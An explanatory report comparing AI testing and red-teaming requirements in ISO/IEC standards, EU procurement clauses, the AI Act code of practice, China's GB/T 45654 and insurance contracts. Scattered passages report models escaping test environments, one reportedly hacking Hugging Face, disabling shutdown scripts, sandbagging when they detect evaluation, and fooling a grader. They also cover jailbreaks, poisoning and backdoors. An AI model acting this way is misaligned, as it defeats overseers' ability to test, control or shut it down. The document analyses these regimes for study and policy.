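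An outside certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. It normally returns every year for a smaller check and repeats the full audit after three years. In July 2026, for example, the South African security company Snode announced certification of its "artificial intelligence management system" (ITWeb, *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance*, 2026). Such certificates do not include model test results.

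Testing does come into the audit. One of the standard's controls calls for the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and the criteria it uses. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the decision, though a company that develops chatbots would have trouble justifying this one. An audit of the supplier's testing might go like this:

| The auditor looks for | The supplier could show | The city still would not know |
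|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment | A register of possible harms, with scores and owners | Whether the register left out an important harm |
| A testing procedure | A rule that staff test each release against set criteria | Whether the test is hard enough to find faults |
| Proof that staff followed it | The dated plan, prompts and results for one or two releases | How the version it is buying performed |
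| A response to failures | A record of the fault, the decision and the person who made it | Whether the repair stops a slightly different attack |
| Oversight by management | An internal audit report and minutes of a review meeting | Whether the managers understood the results |

The auditor samples these records and interviews staff, but does not usually attack the chatbot. If the supplier's procedure called for a two-hour prompt session before each release, clear notes from those sessions could be good evidence that the supplier followed it. The auditor could issue a finding against a supplier that ran the three-month expert campaign but lost the records. A supplier could still be certified after a bad test result if it recorded the fault and followed its own rules in deciding what to do.

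The certificate is useful to a buyer because a supplier that keeps risk registers, investigates faults and submits to yearly audits is probably less likely to ship an untested update. It also saves the buyer from checking those arrangements itself.

Some suppliers claim more. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group announced that its certified framework lets customers "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one". Customers could reasonably skip asking whether Aventra has an AI policy, but they would still need to check whether its workforce software treats their employees fairly or leaks their data, because an audit of the management system does not establish either.

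A buyer who receives a certificate should first read its scope, which may cover only some of the supplier's offices or products. The buyer should next request the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier adopted and excluded. The buyer can then ask for the product's test records, which the supplier should have if its management system works.

The six questions show how differently the three documents deal with testing:

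| Question | TS 42119-2 | Proposal for TS 42119-8 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | An AI system and its components | A generative system that turns text into text | The organisation's management system |
| For which failure? | Risks that the organisation identifies | Poor quality, including safety problems | Departures from the standard or the organisation's own procedures |
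| By whom? | No particular tester | No particular tester | An outside certification body |
| With how much effort? | In proportion to the risk | No minimum number of prompts | Enough to sample records and interview staff |
| What counts as passing? | Criteria that the organisation sets | No numerical threshold | No serious breach left uncorrected |
| What follows from failing? | The organisation decides how to treat the risk | A matter for the contract | The certification body can refuse or withdraw the certificate |

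### Whether a standard should name the tests

The proposal for TS 42119-8 describes a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that sets out what testers must address and deliberately leaves technical details, such as the minimum number of prompts, to them.

One reason to write standards this way is that specific details can become outdated before publication. TS 42119-7 has been in preparation for more than a year and a half, and any list of jailbreaks from its first month would now be badly out of date. A minimum number of prompts also wouldn't guarantee a useful test. A tester could meet a minimum of 5,000 with variations on the same insult, while a skilled team might learn more from 50 conversations. Technology-neutral wording also lets one document cover language models, medical classifiers and future systems.

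The voting rules also favour standards that specify a testing process over standards that set limits on harmful outputs. Countries with different laws on speech and privacy can agree that a supplier should identify harmful outputs and test for them, but they would have more trouble agreeing on which outputs are harmful or how many are tolerable. European regulators, who want standards that support their own AI law, face the same difficulty among fewer countries.

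But qualitative wording works against the proposal's aim of making results comparable. Two suppliers following TS 42119-8 could count different safety faults, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with political bias, and the buyer could not compare their reports even though both conformed to the standard.

The more serious objection is that TS 42119-2 bases tests on the risks an organisation has identified, so the organisation can conform without any open-ended search for others. For example, a supplier that had never considered excessive flattery a risk would have had no reason to test for this fault, which OpenAI missed in GPT-4o.

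Propensity tests are optional for a similar reason. TS 42119-2 calls it "essential" to repeat the initial model tests periodically while a system is in use. This will catch a model whose performance declines as its inputs change, but may not catch one that recognises the tests and behaves well each time. A supplier that listed such behaviour as a risk would have to decide how to treat it, but could choose to accept it.

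These documents allow buyers to ask for more, and the Pentagon can do so because it has its own testers. A city with two IT staff is more likely to cite a standard because it doesn't know what to ask for, and it would then have to accept the supplier's choices.

A standard could address this without listing attacks or setting a score. It could require some open-ended search, testers from outside the development team, and disclosure to the customer of every risk the supplier accepted without testing. Until one does, the city can put those terms in its own contract. The contract could name the harms the supplier must test for, and require the supplier to follow TS 42119-2 and get the city's written agreement before accepting any untested risk.

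## European purchasing clauses and the AI Act code of practice

A European city that buys a chatbot can base its testing terms on the model contract clauses that the European Union (EU) offers public buyers. These clauses mostly use the language of product safety and contain neither "alignment" nor "red teaming". The EU also regulates the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and it has a code of practice to help them comply. The code, which AI researchers helped to write, covers red teaming, misalignment and models that deceive their testers.

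### The model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that a public body can attach to its contract, and it binds a supplier only if the buyer includes it. The law blog Inside Privacy describes the clauses as non-binding and dates the latest version to 5 March 2025. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk.

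The "high-risk" label comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers, for example, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the housing benefit rules would probably fall outside the category, but the city could still choose the stricter clauses. Before delivery, the supplier would then have to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
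2. take measures to remove or reduce those risks;
3. test whether the measures work and whether the chatbot complies with the clauses, in the city's own environment if the city asks;
4. give the city the records.

Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the supplier would have to cover both, although it could leave them out under NIST's definition of safety. The supplier must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a pass mark, such as 98% accuracy on benefit questions, must be set before testing starts.

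The clauses leave the buyer to fill in the numbers. The annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." If the city leaves the annex blank, the supplier has promised only an "appropriate" level. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, much as it would under ISO and IEC's TS 42119-2.

The definition of the system's "intended purpose" helps the buyer because it includes uses that the supplier describes in its sales materials. If the supplier promises advice in eight languages in a brochure, it would struggle to argue that it had to manage the risk of errors only in English.

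### Attacks, audits and default

The clauses require an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity" but do not define safety. Another annex requires the system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its behaviour. It mentions data poisoning, tampering with a model's pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information.

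The list comes almost word for word from Article 15 of the AI Act, with one change. Under the Act, a supplier's technical solutions "shall include", where appropriate, measures against these attacks, while under the clauses the solutions "may include" them. The city should therefore write the measures it wants into the annex.

The annex would cover a hidden instruction in an applicant's bank statement, because an outsider planted it. It covers a jailbreak by a resident less clearly, because the resident is an authorised user, though the supplier should probably treat the jailbreak as foreseeable misuse. In either case, the supplier could test its defences with a fixed set of known attacks, and the clauses do not require it to search for new ones.

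The supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself, but the city may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The city may also hire an independent auditor, interview staff and publish the conclusions. If the audit finds a defect, the city sets a reasonable deadline for repair, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. It also loses its fee for helping with the audit. These consequences are clearer than those in most of the US documents.

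In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary offers little help in putting the clauses into practice. The blank annexes support this criticism, because the buyer has to fill in the accuracy levels and security measures, which are the parts a small city most needs help with.

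### Adversarial testing under Article 55

The AI Act places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

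Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). But standardised protocols are only starting to appear, as NIST acknowledges for benchmarks.

The Act leaves the choice of testers open. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to "internal or independent external testing". An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, and lists alignment next to fine-tuning as a way for developers to adapt a model, without specifying what the result should be.

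### What the code tells developers to evaluate

Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Yoshua Bengio is a well-known machine learning researcher, and several of the other chairs work on AI governance or safety, which helps explain the chapter's vocabulary.

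| Term | Meaning in the code |
|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A technique for assessing systemic risk, which developers can use at any stage of the assessment |
| Propensities | A model's "inclinations or tendencies" to behave in certain ways |
| Deception | Behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, including doing badly on purpose when the model detects a test |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
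| Red-teaming | In model evaluation, one method of adversarial testing; in the security appendix, a way to find gaps in the company's network and physical security |

The definition of model evaluation has little detail, but the code adds much more. Developers must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, which TS 42119-2 does not require. Besides red teaming and benchmarks, the suggested methods include studies of uplift (the subject of NIST's latest draft) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault in order to study it.

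Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to the code, loss of control may arise from "misalignment with human intent or values", deception, power-seeking or a model's ability to copy or improve itself. Recital 110 of the AI Act had already linked control to alignment, mentioning "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

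The code uses "red-teaming" in two senses, which could cause confusion. For example, a developer that reported "frequent red-teaming" might mean that a security firm had tried to get into its offices. According to the glossary, the drafters avoided "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, but they did not take the same care with "red-teaming".

### Testers, access and effort

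The code is also unusually specific about who does the testing. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which they can show through a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The developer must give them adequate computing power, staff and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This is an example rather than a strict minimum, but it would make the two-hour prompt session hard for a developer to defend.

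The testers should also get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must try to prevent a model from hiding its abilities, and testers must put at least as much effort into drawing out those abilities as the relevant attackers could. Testers must also attack any safeguard the developer relies on. The code does not define "adequate", so a developer and an outside tester could disagree about whether an ordinary connection to the model is enough.

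Developers must use independent outside evaluators in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions. They can also skip it if they search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fail to find qualified evaluators. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

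An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, so hiring an outside firm isn't necessarily enough. A small laboratory that earns most of its income from one developer looks financially dependent, but the code doesn't set a limit on that share.

After release, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

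### Who sets the pass mark

The developer must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the model meets the criteria. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risk.

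This is a pass mark with a real consequence, although the developer chooses both the tiers and the acceptable level. Capability tests also count for more than propensity tests, because developers must define the tiers by capabilities and "may additionally" include propensities. A developer could therefore judge the risk of losing control of its model acceptable because the model lacks the ability to evade oversight, even if tests suggested that it would try.

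That argument is sensible for a weak model, and capability results may be more trustworthy than behavioural ones when models can recognise a test of their behaviour. The argument becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model can evade oversight, the developer has to show either that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not try to evade them, and current tests cannot rule out that it would try.

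### How close the code is to research usage

Of the US, European and international documents described so far, the code uses language closest to that of AI safety researchers. It distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which the OMB and ISO documents do not. It also addresses models that behave differently when they are being tested, the problem that made Apollo Research doubt its own results on Claude.

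The developer must also give the regulator a specification of how it intends the model to behave. This includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, what it should refuse, and its system prompt. Much current research treats alignment as behaving as intended, so a tester could assess alignment by comparing the model's behavior with the specification, but the code does not expressly require this.

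The match is incomplete because the code does not define "alignment", "human intent" or "human values", which leaves open whose intentions count. The code also treats misalignment only as a possible source of systemic risk. The coding agent that fooled its grader was misaligned in the research sense, but the code would require its developer to address that behaviour only if it could contribute to large-scale harm.

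The list of propensities also separates misalignment from discriminatory bias, false statements and power-seeking, although each of these is an alignment problem to some group of researchers. Khlaaf might welcome part of this approach, because the code treats misalignment as one possible cause of harm and does not equate alignment with safety. She would probably still object to assessing a general-purpose model apart from a particular use. The code partly meets that objection by requiring tests with the tools and software that customers are likely to connect to the model.

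### The six questions applied

| Question | Model clauses, high-risk version | Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | The system that the buyer receives | The model, including versions with few safeguards |
| For which failure? | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and poor accuracy, robustness or security | Systemic risks, always including the four in the code |
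| By whom? | The supplier, with a right for the buyer to audit | The developer and, unless an exception applies, independent evaluators |
| With how much effort? | No minimum | State-of-the-art methods, with 20 business days or more for most risks |
| What counts as passing? | Thresholds that exist before the test; the supplier judges the remaining risk | Criteria that the developer sets, with a safety margin |
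| What follows from failing? | Repair, and default if the supplier misses a deadline after an audit | The developer may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |

The city needs the first set of tests even if its supplier uses a model that has been through the second. False advice about housing benefit harms residents but is not a systemic risk, so the developer's evaluators would have no reason to look for it. The city also cannot enforce the code, because the developer makes its commitments to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer sends the Office its full report and publishes a summary only where necessary to deal with systemic risks.

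### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes the company's complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". No major Chinese developer is on the list.

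The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows developers to sign the safety chapter even if they don't develop one of the most capable models, so a signature doesn't necessarily mean that a company does. The FAQ also requires companies that don't sign to show compliance in another way. Meta, which did not sign, therefore has the same duties under the Act as signatories but has to work out its own evidence. For signatories, the Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether they follow the code.

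### Harmonised standards

According to the code's objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. A company gets more protection from conforming to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators presume that a company conforming to such a standard meets the legal requirements it covers. They can still challenge the company, but they have to overcome that presumption.

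According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. CSET's explanation of the code says that the code also gives this presumption, which appears to be wrong.

Standards for high-risk systems are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 the Commission announced the listing of the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers a supplier's quality management, so it provides little more information about how a particular chatbot performs than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. The remaining standards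 were still in development.

Critics have also said the process is hard to follow from outside. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had taken the matter up with the Commission. The drafting matters to the public because a weak standard would make it easier for a supplier to claim that it had met the law.

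Buyers cannot assume that a standard is harmonised because it has "EN" in its name. The prefix only marks a European standard, and some of these are adopted ISO and IEC documents. The same caution applies to ETSI EN 304 223, a security standard for AI models and systems that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based on a voluntary British code. When the UK government consulted on that code, it said the work concerned cybersecurity risks to AI and not wider issues such as safety.

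The testing duty in EN 304 223 has the same focus. As part of a security assessment, developers must test the models and systems they release. The organisation that operates a system must also test it before deployment, with the developer's support. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them. A supplier could meet this duty without checking whether its chatbot gives correct advice about benefits or behaves differently when it detects a test.

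### Application dates and enforcement

The missing standards were one reason why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. An amending law of May 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the dates, so the main duties now apply as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission |
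| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

A city that attaches the model clauses to a contract now can therefore require risk management and testing a year before the law does.

The Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman also raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

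So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into outside organisations' systems. In one case, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

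Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The code is clearer, since signatories agree to manage systemic risk during development as well as after release. They also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail, including how they had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, which objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. The AI Office would then need testers who can repeat a developer's evaluations, because a written answer cannot show whether the original testers missed something.

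## China's security standard for generative AI

China's standard for chatbots and other generative AI services requires at least 90% of a model's answers to the test questions to be acceptable, whereas most of the US and European documents leave the pass mark to the buyer or the developer. The Chinese standard also specifies how many questions to ask and how often the model should refuse.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024 as a technical document (TC260-003). China's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards agency (SAC) turned most of it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the national standard, alongside universities and government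 bodies. CSET has translated it under the same title (SAMR and SAC, 2025).

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security. The drafters' own English titles for both versions include "Basic security requirements", but CSET chose "safety" in most places because the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

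No single English word fits 安全 throughout. SAMR and SAC's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) uses the same heading for the duty to separate training systems from the systems that serve users and for the method of checking this. CSET translated that heading as "Model Environment Security" in one place and "Model Environment Safety" in the other. The drafters also use "security data annotation" as the English name for labelling that teaches a model to give safer answers.

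This could mislead a foreign buyer. If a supplier offered "a security assessment under GB/T 45654", the buyer's IT staff might assume that someone had tried to attack the system, but the main test examines what the chatbot writes. The standard also requires some security work, including monitoring for injection attacks, code audits and regular checks for backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). However, it suggests assessing this work by reading the supplier's plans, logs and records. The standard uses neither the Chinese term for alignment nor the one for red teaming.

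### How the assessment fits into registration

A company must register a public generative AI service before launch if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Seven government bodies issued the underlying rules, the Interim Measures, in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, explains that TC260-003 set the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of those rules. Under TC260-003, the process runs as follows:

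1. The provider, or an outside agency that it hires, checks the service against every provision on training data, the model, safeguards and question banks.
2. It marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence.
3. It concludes that the service meets the requirements fully, partly or not at all.
4. If the provider did the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legality sign the report.
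5. The provider submits the report when it registers.

Failing a provision does not automatically end the process. The provider can argue that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply. TC260 does not explain how the authorities should treat a service that only partly meets the requirements.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which companies do not have to follow unless something else obliges them to. Much of the pressure to follow this one comes from registration, just as a contract makes a voluntary standard binding by citing it. The standard covers services to the public, so it would not apply to an assistant used only by a company's own staff.

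### The 31 risks and the pass marks

Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health | 50 |
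| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Some of these categories would be familiar to a Western tester, while others enforce political censorship. The list covers few ordinary mistakes. If the city's chatbot misstated a housing benefit rule, the answer might count as "false and harmful information", or as grossly inaccurate if the assessor considered housing advice a sensitive service. Otherwise, the provider only has to take technical measures to improve accuracy, and no score applies.

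The provider builds three banks of questions and should update them at least monthly. The assessor then draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answers |
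| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refusals |

In the 2025 version, people judge one sample of 1,000 answers and software judges another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must be acceptable. The 2024 version required three samples because it treated keyword checks and classification models as separate methods. For training data, people check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of what it checks must be acceptable.

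The two versions give these figures different legal weight.

| Question | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | The model's direct output | The same |
| For which failure? | 31 risks in a normative appendix, and wrong refusals | The same risks in an appendix "for reference", and wrong refusals |
| By whom? | The provider or an outside agency | The provider, with regulators and outside assessors free to use the standard |
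| With how much effort? | Sample sizes are requirements; bank sizes are recommendations | Both are in an appendix for reference |
| What counts as passing? | All the marks are requirements | Only the 90% mark is a requirement |
| What follows from failing? | The provider explains the failure in its report | The provider must promptly deal with problems that monitoring reveals |

A contract that only required conformity with the 2025 standard would therefore bind the supplier to 90% acceptable answers, but not clearly to a test of 1,000 questions. Even the definition of an acceptable answer comes from a note that points to the appendix of risks. A drafter who wants the whole test to be binding should make both appendices mandatory. The binding text is stricter than the test on refusals. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content,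 and to answer all others, while the test's 5% allowances appear only in the appendix.

### What a passing model can get wrong

A sample of 1,000 questions measures the overall rate of acceptable answers well, with a margin of error of about two percentage points if the rate is 90%. It is much less informative about any one risk.

The minimums for the separate risks add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can use the other 870 for subjects that its model handles well. The sample is half the bank, so it includes about 25 questions on a risk that has 50 in the bank, and about 10 on a risk that has 20. If the bank had 50 questions each on terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, a model that failed all of those sampled would have about 75 failures, and would pass if it answered everything else acceptably.

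That model would probably fail the refusal test. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must include at least 20 on each political and discrimination risk, so a sample of 300 includes about 12 on each. A model that answered all the sampled questions on three of these risks would give about 36 answers, which is over the limit of 15. If it did so on only one risk, it would give about 12 and usually pass.

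Privacy is less protected because the refusal bank doesn't have to cover it. A chatbot that revealed personal information every time a test question asked for it might fail only 10 questions in 1,000. The city would need a separate privacy test with its own failure limit.

A perfect score also proves less than it appears to. If a model fails a proportion p of all similar questions, the chance that n independent questions produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the sample cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

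(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples, so the first two rows below use the exact formula.

| Questions with no failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10, the likely number for a less heavily tested risk | 26% |
| 25, the likely number for a political or discrimination risk | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

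After a perfect result on 1,000 questions, a service that received a million such questions a day could still give 3,000 unacceptable answers daily.

### Common failures and hidden ones

The method works well for detecting faults that a single question can easily provoke, such as insults, stereotypes and some kinds of illegal advice. A company can rerun the questions after each update at little expense, and fixed pass marks let officials require the same score from different companies.

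The 90% mark is also stricter than it looks because the standard defines generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider therefore can't pass by filtering out the model's bad answers. Providers must also screen what users type and employ people to monitor the service, so users may see fewer bad answers than testers do, but no mark in the standard measures how well the whole product works.

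The test will usually miss rare faults. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such answer. That answer would count as one of the 100 permitted failures, with the same weight as a mild stereotype. Adversarial testers would instead study the answer and try to reproduce it.

The formula assumes that a model fails as often in the test as in normal use, which may not hold if the model can recognise the test. If it behaves well whenever it is given a typical test question, more questions of the same kind will not reveal the fault. The standard also requires backdoor checks, which could find some hidden behaviour that an attacker planted, but it prescribes no method for them and sets no pass mark.

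Ordinary training can also weaken the test. SAMR and SAC suggest that developers collect questions that make their model produce risky output, use them to improve the model and then test it again. Finding these questions takes some adversarial work, and training on them is a sensible way to fix faults. But the standard does not require developers to exclude them from the question bank for the final assessment, so a high score may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the questions.

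Outsiders would struggle to fill the gap through the public service, because a red team using an ordinary account could lose access early in its testing. Under the 2024 version, providers were to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets each provider choose and publish its own limit.

### How the marks may shape models

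A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so it counts as an acceptable answer. A model that refused everything would score 100% on acceptable answers and on required refusals, and would fail only because of the limit on excessive refusals.

That limit has some force because the questions a model should answer must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as sex, age and health. A provider that blocked every prompt containing a politically sensitive word would probably refuse too many of these questions. The provider has to train the model to distinguish neutral questions about Chinese history from ones that invite an attack on the state, and to answer the neutral ones in a way the assessor will accept. The US tests of political bias also count unnecessary refusals as a fault, but in China the state sets the political limits.

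The test need not cover excessive refusals on other subjects, so a model could refuse harmless questions about foreign tax law without lowering its score. The provider of a specialised model can also leave irrelevant subjects out of the questions the model should answer and include them among those it should refuse. A housing chatbot could therefore refuse to discuss Chinese history and still pass.

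No public study appears to isolate the effect of these marks on model behaviour. CAISI's results for DeepSeek fit the incentives, since the models repeated inaccurate government narratives but were easy to manipulate with a common jailbreak. The results are weak evidence about the standard, however, because China's other censorship rules, DeepSeek's training data and the company's priorities could explain the same pattern. CAISI also published its results before the 2025 version took effect.

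There is also little evidence on compliance. Geopolitechs, a blog on Chinese technology policy, quotes TC260's claim that companies had "widely practised" the 2024 document, but the committee was describing its own work. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update models. Published registration results would help, particularly if they showed how successive versions of one model performed on questions inside and outside the 31 risks.

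### Loss of control in later frameworks

The 2024 document mentioned the risks that alignment researchers study. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in Chapter 4, and the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so a provider could complete its report without testing for any of these risks. The 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

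TC260 covers the subject in a separate series of AI safety governance frameworks, published each September since 2024. According to China Daily, the second version added a principle on preventing loss of control and an addendum calling for ultimate human control and value alignment. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control in that version, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

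The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes much closer to research usage. It warns that insufficient "safety alignment" during training can leave a model unable to internalise safety rules. The phrase here concerns what the model has learned, whereas ISO and IEC's draft uses it for safeguards.

The framework also describes behaviour that a question bank would miss. It reports that some models have changed or disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop. Others have deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being evaluated, or broken out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations, which would include those in its own standard.

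These warnings are not yet as binding as the 90% mark. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the framework's purpose as building consensus and improving the response to risk, and the framework does not appear to be a condition of registration. A buyer could still make parts of it binding by writing a test into a contract. To test shutdown, testers could give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway through and check whether it had altered the script. If it obeyed in all 300 trials, the buyer could rule out a failure rate above about 1% under those conditions, provided the agent did not recognise the test. Insufficient alignment is harder to write into a contract, because the parties would first have to agree on which rules the model should have internalised and what would count as evidence.

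Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that Chinese authorities had started building a shared, state-led benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and false answers. If providers had to use it, they could no longer fill a question bank with subjects that suit their own models. But officials would have to keep the questions secret, as with DualChem.

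## Red teaming in commercial contracts and insurance

In China, a provider tests a chatbot so that it can register the service. Private companies more often test because a supplier or insurer may otherwise refuse to pay for a loss. Microsoft defends some customers against copyright claims only if they have tested for copying. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, can help its holder buy insurance. But some insurers have started to exclude losses from generative AI, regardless of how much the company has tested.

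### Microsoft's copyright commitment

A language model sometimes repeats text or code from its training data, and the copyright owner may sue the business that published the copy. In its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against such claims and to pay if they lose in court. The commitment covers Microsoft's Copilot assistants and Azure OpenAI, a cloud service on which businesses build products with OpenAI's models.

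Microsoft sets five conditions in its Product Terms, the standard contract for its online services. The customer must leave the safety systems on, have the rights to its input, and not use output that it knows or should know is likely to infringe. The claim must not concern trademarks. Finally, if the customer can configure a product's safety systems or "metaprompt" (Microsoft's word for a system prompt), it must carry out the mitigations that Microsoft publishes on a separate page, including a test.

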